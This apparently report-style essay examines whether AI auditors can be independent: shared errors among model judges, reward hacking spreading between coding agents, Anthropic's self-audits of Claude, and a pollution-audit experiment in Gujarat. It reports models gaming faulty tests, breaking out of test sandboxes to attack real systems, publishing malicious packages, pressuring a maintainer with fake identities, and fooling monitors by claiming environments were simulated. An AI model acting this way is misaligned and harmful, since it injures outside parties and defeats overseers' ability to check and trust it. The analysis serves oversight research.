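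Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

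When judges share errors, a difference between two models can also look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two models on a hundred questions, an analyst might treat the results as a thousand separate observations. Hossain and colleagues tested this approach on one topic with a panel of weaker judges. It produced a statistically significant result in 79 percent of their hundred-question samples, compared with 52 percent when they counted each question once.

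### Cheating that spreads between agents

Two systems can also become dependent by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in AI coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test. An agent could honestly let the test fail or report it, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

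Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier code. An automatic check labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

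The cheat also spread to different models. When GPT-4.1 agents could see one accepted cheat, the share that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent, and two open models from other developers also became more likely to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this result isn't a reason to trust every Claude model.

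These agents were all solving programming problems, not auditing. Still, the results suggest that buying an auditor from another company may not be enough if the auditor reads the audited system's record of misconduct that went unpunished. Both systems could then follow the same bad example even if they share no components.

Vaid also had a GPT-5.6 Luna reviewer check code written by GPT-5.6 Luna agents. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so a judge can catch a violation that is plain in the code even when it shares a model with the agent that wrote it. But 59 of the 172 agents that next saw those cheats then cheated, although the record marked nearly all of the earlier cheats as rejected.

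Warnings worked better when they came early. When one member of a team had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the experiments tried this.

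### Other vendors, fixed checks and people

Choosing judges from other companies addresses the simplest form of self-preference but has done less to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges to 1.93. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel outperformed each individual judge.

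Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and decision models, a cheaper alternative for grading, made correlated errors.

Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing strong judges with weaker ones. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.88 to 3.83 judges. The panel's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on general questions and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on safety questions. But on the general questions, the three strongest judges did better on their own, with 93.3 percent.

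The joint-miss formula shows what an auditor gains and loses by pairing a leading model with a small one instead of another leading model. In that study, the leading models were wrong on about 11 percent of general questions, and the errors of those from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, so two of them would both be wrong on about 5.3 percent of questions. The small models were wrong on 34 percent, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, so a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8 percent. That is slightly better, but the pair would also disagree on about 35 percent of questions instead of 11 percent, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

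More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes add little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their typical mistakes, but the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges.

A fixed check, such as an answer key or a test script, isn't trained on the same text as the model, so it can expose errors that a panel of models shares. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure each judge's error separately for each model it grades. A fixed check can still contain its author's mistakes. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments rejected every correct program and accepted the ones that cheated, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would have missed any fault common to all 28 of their programs. Fixed checks also can't replace an AI judge for open-ended replies.

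People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people, however, because the annotators' majority answer counted as correct even if most of them had made the same mistake.

Human review is also slow and expensive. Ansari and colleagues reported their results before their physician review was finished, so it isn't clear whether doctors would agree with the judges that favoured their own answers or with the others. Hossain and colleagues suggest having people label a small sample, which auditors can use to measure the judges' shared errors and choose a voting method. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted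 labels needed by more than half.

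## Anthropic's models as auditors of Anthropic's models

Anthropic uses its Claude models to test new Claude models before release, read records of what models have done, and search for accidents that nobody noticed at the time. In August 2026, a Claude model also reviewed Anthropic's published assessment of the risks its models pose. All of this is first-party auditing, and the auditor is often closely related to the model it audits or another copy of it.

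In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The investigations that followed give an unusually detailed record of what auditors of this kind catch and miss.

### One model probes, another grades

Petri is a program that tests how an AI model behaves in made-up situations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Petri audit involves an auditor model, a target model and a judge model, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

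A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide an accounting error to please its boss". The auditor invents the company, writes the boss's messages, and makes up a result whenever the target tries to open a spreadsheet or send an email. If an approach produces nothing useful, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. The judge then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour against fixed criteria. Petri comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions, and Anthropic says that testing a new idea takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

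Whoever runs Petri chooses the models it uses. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), version 3.0, released in May 2026, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. At the same time, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, so the public tool no longer belongs to a company whose products it tests. But Anthropic assesses its own models with an internal version that has more features, and it still picks the auditor and the judge for those assessments.

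The experiments on self-preference are a reason to worry about a Claude judge scoring a Claude target. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders when it investigated the 2026 attacks. It says that, as a precaution, staff read outputs the graders had flagged, though there were too many outputs to check them all. As a further precaution, it says it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

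Comparisons help if a grader's error is steady. Suppose a grader is lenient only towards Claude models and reports their misconduct as 5 percentage points too low. The error cancels when researchers compare one Claude model's behaviour in two situations, but all 5 points count in Claude's favour when they compare it with another company's model. These comparisons don't measure the leniency itself, but having people grade a sample would.

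### A scenario nobody had written

Before the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic published its own assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model that it supplies to selected partners without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It rated the model's behaviour as about level with Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of other developers' models. It also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. A Claude judge that was lenient towards Claude models would distort the comparison with other developers' models most.

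In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what followed. It explained that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution among the permitted targets. A judge from another company would also have missed the problem, because it would have had no such transcript to grade.

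Anthropic has since written that scenario and run it with its internal auditing tool. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. An automated audit built by Anthropic can therefore detect serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, if someone first thinks of the right scenario to test.

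### The search that missed a set of transcripts

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

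Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment. There were about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many, and because the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them.

The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. They scanned the transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether the first three incidents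 were the only ones.

According to Anthropic's account, the missing transcripts were never properly scanned, so a blind spot shared by Claude models doesn't explain this case well. If a Claude model had read the January transcript and seen nothing wrong with it, it might have had the same fault as the model it was auditing. Another company's model or a person would have done no better with the same incomplete collection.

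This looks like the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, made worse by haste. Accountants guard against it by comparing a list with a record kept for another purpose. An AI developer could, for example, compare its list of test transcripts with its computing bills. Anthropic found the gap because it had to assemble the evidence a second time for an outsider, METR, and would have found it even if METR had read none of the transcripts.

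### Four hundred and eighty-one million transcripts

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of model training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

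Searching so broadly was a sensible response to the earlier mistake, because the search no longer relied on staff's beliefs about which tests had internet access. The first stage also looked for something quite concrete, so it depended less on an AI model's judgement. However, the search could find an incident only if both stages flagged it. If each stage independently caught 95 percent of incidents, the whole search would catch about 90 percent. The second stage reviewed only what the first had flagged, so it could reduce false alarms but not recover incidents the first had missed.

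Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time ((1/2)⁴ = 0.0625), and one that catches 85 percent would do so about half the time. So the result is decent evidence that the search catches more than half of such incidents, but weak evidence that it catches nearly all of them. This estimate is a little generous, because Anthropic already knew about the four, and incidents found by earlier searches may be easier to find than the rest.

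### When the monitor believes the model

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

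One experiment did much to change its view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from the systems it was attacking, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent.

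A fresh copy of a model can evidently recognise evidence that the original explained away. Similarly, Vaid's reviewer rejected cheats by agents that shared its model. The material a copy has already read can matter as much as which model it is.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that come with Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new offline monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, caught the other two incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statement that everything was simulated as true. These tests used known incidents, and Anthropic built some of the monitors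 after those incidents, so the monitors may do worse on incidents it hasn't anticipated.

The offline monitor's failure is the closest thing in these investigations to a common-mode failure. It is unclear whether a monitor from another company would have done better. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulated versions of a later incident, other companies' models also justified harmful actions with bad arguments that the people affected weren't real.

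Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, including some that rewarded cheating, but staff wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. As a result, flawed exercises stayed in use longer.

### Reading 133 million exchanges afterwards

Offline monitoring can cover a great deal of material, though it can't stop an action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of Claude. The report also gives figures for one very large offline review, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

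From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message those users had sent.

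Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen safeguard tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

Reading flagged transcripts shows how often a monitor raises a false alarm, but not how much misuse it overlooks. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts may not reveal this either, because serious misuse is so rare. If staff read 300 and found nothing, the true rate of misuse among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1 percent. A better test is to plant known examples of misuse among the transcripts and count how many the monitor flags.

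The worst failure came before Sonnet 5 was involved. For eleven months, the ordinary monitoring had no record to read, so it made no difference which company's model did the monitoring. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations was also weak. Before the July incidents, it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents, and it now runs a live monitor on its own cybersecurity tests.

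### Claude reviews the Risk Report

In its 186-page Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". In Section 2.20 of the Risk Report, Claude reviews that assessment.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code, and had it review a draft of Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, and whether more than necessary had been removed from the public version. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first declared its interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It then called the draft candid and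 largely faithful.

Mythos 5's review also criticized one part of the assessment as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The assessment relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed all mention of an incident that the review described as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, although it could have included a less detailed account. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating.

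Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report anyway and included the review. In practice, the company treated the review as a comment for readers to weigh rather than a condition the report had to meet.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, because a reviewer that depends on the company in every way has no obvious reason to invent faults, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish them unless they were sound. The praise is harder to rely on. Mythos 5 was one of the main models the assessment covered, and less than a month later Anthropic reported that the model did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning. Nobody outside the company can check the "largely faithful" verdict without seeing the same Slack channels. METR, which received non-public material for its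 own review that autumn, was considerably harsher.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi came to view Anthropic moderately more positively, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Claude's review addresses that assumption, and it found a missing incident. But Anthropic decided what Claude could access and what readers would see of its findings, so the review offers little reassurance to readers who already doubt Anthropic.

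### What an outsider can't easily do

The best argument for self-auditing is the amount of material to review. If a person needed five minutes for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, the job would take about 380 working years. Five minutes is a low estimate, because the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. A company that did not use its models to read transcripts would leave almost all of them unread.

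Unlike an auditor who sees only the finished model, an insider can also act during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month, and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or being broken.

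Some tools also require access to the model itself. To study the July incidents, Anthropic's researchers replayed transcripts from chosen points with small changes and examined the numbers inside the model as it worked. For example, a reminder about which systems were off limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

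However, developers partly decide how much access outsiders get. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's investigators transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. An outsider with that kind of access could also use AI models, including another company's, to search the transcripts quickly and at scale, and a developer can share its own automated tools.

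### Two reports on the same runs

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident while comparing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

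In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had no monitor watching the test itself and noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

The two rates are 21 percent (9 of 43) and about 3 percent (1 of 35). This difference seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models. But the figures come from only one challenge, and the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

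UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident separately and published on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine Mythos 5 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accompanies a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, for which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. They found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed.

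This agrees well with what Anthropic had found in the PyPI incident, where stronger evidence that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The agreement carries some weight because the two organisations had different interests to protect. Anthropic had built the model, while AISI had designed the test, left internet access open, and in some runs given faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Both organisations admitted their own faults.

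According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reports found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models are more aware of being tested.

Anthropic had already leaned towards training as the explanation in September, when it reported that adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it credits the company's own work and reflects well on its latest products. The explanation may still be right, but that interest is a good reason for somebody else to test it.

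Simulated tests can't easily settle the question. A model that recognises a simulation might behave well because it suspects that someone is grading it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

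More realistic tests would help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real code and instructions. Their score for how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The targets cheated about as often as before, which is mild evidence that awareness of being audited wasn't driving their behaviour. But these audits tested only for cheating on coding tasks, and most of the transcripts still didn't pass as real.

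Replaying real incidents avoids some of the difficulty. Anthropic's researchers restarted the PyPI transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. Opus 5 held back in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Mythos 5 in 23 percent. On a transcript from another incident, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Each replay also lasted only one turn, and the new model was continuing another model's work.

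Outside testers could run experiments like these on each new model if they had access to it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to the institute for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

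## Changing who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Outside testers don't grade their own work, but they may depend on a developer that chooses and pays them. Few experiments have measured how much this matters. In one of them, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how auditors of factory pollution in Gujarat, in western India, were assigned and paid, then checked whether the auditors' readings were accurate.

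The auditors and the people who checked their work measured pollution with the same technology and standard procedures. The experiment is useful here because it shows what happens when people with different incentives use the same tool.

### How plants chose their auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired a private firm to do the audit. The firm had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

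Auditors needed relevant science or engineering degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Plants could still practise auditor shopping, which means choosing the auditor most likely to give a favourable report. A firm with a reputation for leniency would attract clients. If the firm and the plant agreed on the result beforehand, the firm could also save money by not measuring anything.

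The prices suggest that some firms did this. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and people on both sides said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report.

Auditor shopping is common elsewhere. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of auditing in other industries and its lessons for AI, cites studies of car inspections. Drivers who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that failed their car.

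### The new rules

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants, chosen at random, came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The money came from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study, so the plant had no control over the payment.

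Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They visited the plants unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that rechecks were possible but not where they would happen. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this type, so they weren't competing with the auditors for the same clients.

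In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the recheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the rechecks, a measure of how widely they varied. This put all the pollutants on one scale. Each auditor's score was:

(average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) / 2

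A score of 0 meant the auditor's readings matched the rechecks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules. They had not told the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with true pollution in both groups.

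### Reported and true pollution

The law allowed 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met this limit, but the rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the rechecks found only 19 percent in that range. If plants had been spending just enough on cleaning up to comply, the rechecks would have shown a similar cluster just below the limit.

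The table compares the auditors' readings with the rechecks. The researchers' regression estimates give the approximate levels in the first row.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: rechecks | New rules: auditors | New rules: rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Soot and dust, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

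Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old rules and by about 5 under the new ones. Some auditors under the new rules evidently still made up readings, since a much larger share of their soot and dust readings than of the recheck readings fell just below the limit.

The old-rules plants that the colleges rechecked weren't a fully random sample, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. But the full set of audit reports from both years also supports the finding. Across those reports, readings from plants under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these plants were dirtier to begin with.

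Better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, the difference was slightly larger, at 18 points, with firms reporting more pollution when the plant hadn't hired them.

### How the plants responded

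About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

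The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

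More honest audits therefore changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. An accurate AI audit could likewise change little if nobody can make the developer fix the faults it finds or delay the model.

### Four changes at once

The researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, so they can attribute the difference to the new rules. They can't tell how much each rule contributed, because all the plants in the new system got the same set of rules. The sample was too small to test each rule separately.

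The parts probably worked better together. Without rechecks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and skipped the measurements, or taken a bribe. With rechecks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, since plants could choose whom to hire the next year. Random assignment at the old fee might have sent auditors to plants they couldn't afford to test properly.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time.

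A reform in Italy provides better evidence about the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and mayors used to control the appointments. From December 2012, as each auditor's term ended, the replacement was chosen by random draw, while the rules on pay stayed the same. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Random assignment raised budget surpluses by 8 percent and spending on debt repayment by 9 percent. Before the reform, 57 percent of auditors got a second term. Afterwards only about 1 percent did, so auditors had little to gain from pleasing the mayor.

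Healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of more honest auditing, especially since these auditors also advise towns on their finances. Still, the result suggests that taking away the audited party's choice of auditor can help even when that party still pays.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the experiment, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but still hadn't introduced on-site rechecks by 2019. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment didn't test random assignment and fixed fees without rechecks, and leaving out the rechecks may have made bribery easier. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*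 reports that new national rules in India also provide for random assignment.

### Rechecking an AI audit

The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer who returned to a chimney could get close to the true reading in a single visit. A second AI auditor can rerun four hundred medical questions to check whether the first reported the score honestly. But no quick measurement can establish whether a model will attack real computers in a situation nobody has thought to test.

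Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm. If an AI auditor earns a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor, and both use similar AI judges, it may earn the bonus because both made the same mistake. It would lose the bonus if it found a fault the other had missed.

Duflo and colleagues mention another approach, which the economist Rahman proposed in a theoretical paper. Whoever employs the monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could secretly include a model with a planted fault among those that auditors must test, much as a developer can test its monitor with planted misuse. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, though.

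Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, mostly at a handful of organisations with different specialities. If only two of these organisations can test for biological weapons risks, a random draw still gives the developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers. The pool might grow if outsiders had a fair chance of getting work. In Italy, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after the reform, but they were already qualified accountants, and AI has no similar group of qualified people to draw on.

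### Who could pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited party. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. They do want to see progress by the end of 2026.

Letting the audited party pay is simple and puts the cost on the company whose product needs checking. But Gujarat's old system worked this way, and certification and a three-year limit didn't make the audits honest. Paying can also give the company control over more than the fee. *Outsider Oversight* describes how HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled what the audit covered, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the result.

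Software could make it even easier to shop for a lenient auditor. A polluter has to guess which auditor will be lenient, but an AI developer may be able to run five auditors' test suites in private and then hire the auditor whose suite gives the best score.

Reputation might limit the damage. AI has few auditors, and one that missed an obvious danger could lose the trust that makes its reports worth buying. Duflo's team found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they also point out that recent American financial history shows reputation isn't enough without regulation, even in markets with only a few large auditors.

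If AI companies paid into a pooled fund, no company would pay its own auditor directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund, inspired by the TÜV, Germany's inspection bodies. The first TÜV began as an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies.

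This is close to the assignment and central payment in Gujarat, although the plan doesn't require the choice to be random and has no equivalent of the rechecks. Unlike Gujarat's pool, which didn't depend on the plants, the AI fund would get most of its money from the companies whose models it assessed. No single company could punish an assessor by withholding a fee, but companies that disliked the fund's work could all threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would reduce that risk, but the fund would still have an interest in AI spending continuing to grow, because its income would grow too.

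A regulator could assign auditors regardless of how the money to pay them is raised. *Outsider Oversight* favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. The evidence from Gujarat and Italy supports this more strongly than any other proposal. But a government may want its AI industry to grow, as Gujarat's government wanted more factories, and the audited parties can lobby it. In 2019, Italy's large towns regained the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees. Assignment also does not remove the other kinds of dependence. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed grading system, an auditor assigned by a regulator still gets the lowest grade if it runs the audited company's model on the company's logs.

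Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural employers for auditors. (Two of the paper's many authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in insurers taking on this role.) But an insurer cares only about losses it might cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one. An insurer might also tolerate a lenient auditor to keep a large client, or welcome an alarming report that justifies a higher premium. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance can work here without strong liability laws, because harm from AI could be global and affect many clients at once.

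For ordinary accidents, insurers could use claims to check auditors' ratings, as the rechecks did in Gujarat, though more slowly. If an auditor kept rating chatbots as safe and their makers kept losing lawsuits, the insurer would notice. Insurers can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no claims to check the ratings against.

Business customers could also pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed most when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. But customers have their own conflicts. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe, and each customer would rather let another pay for the audit.

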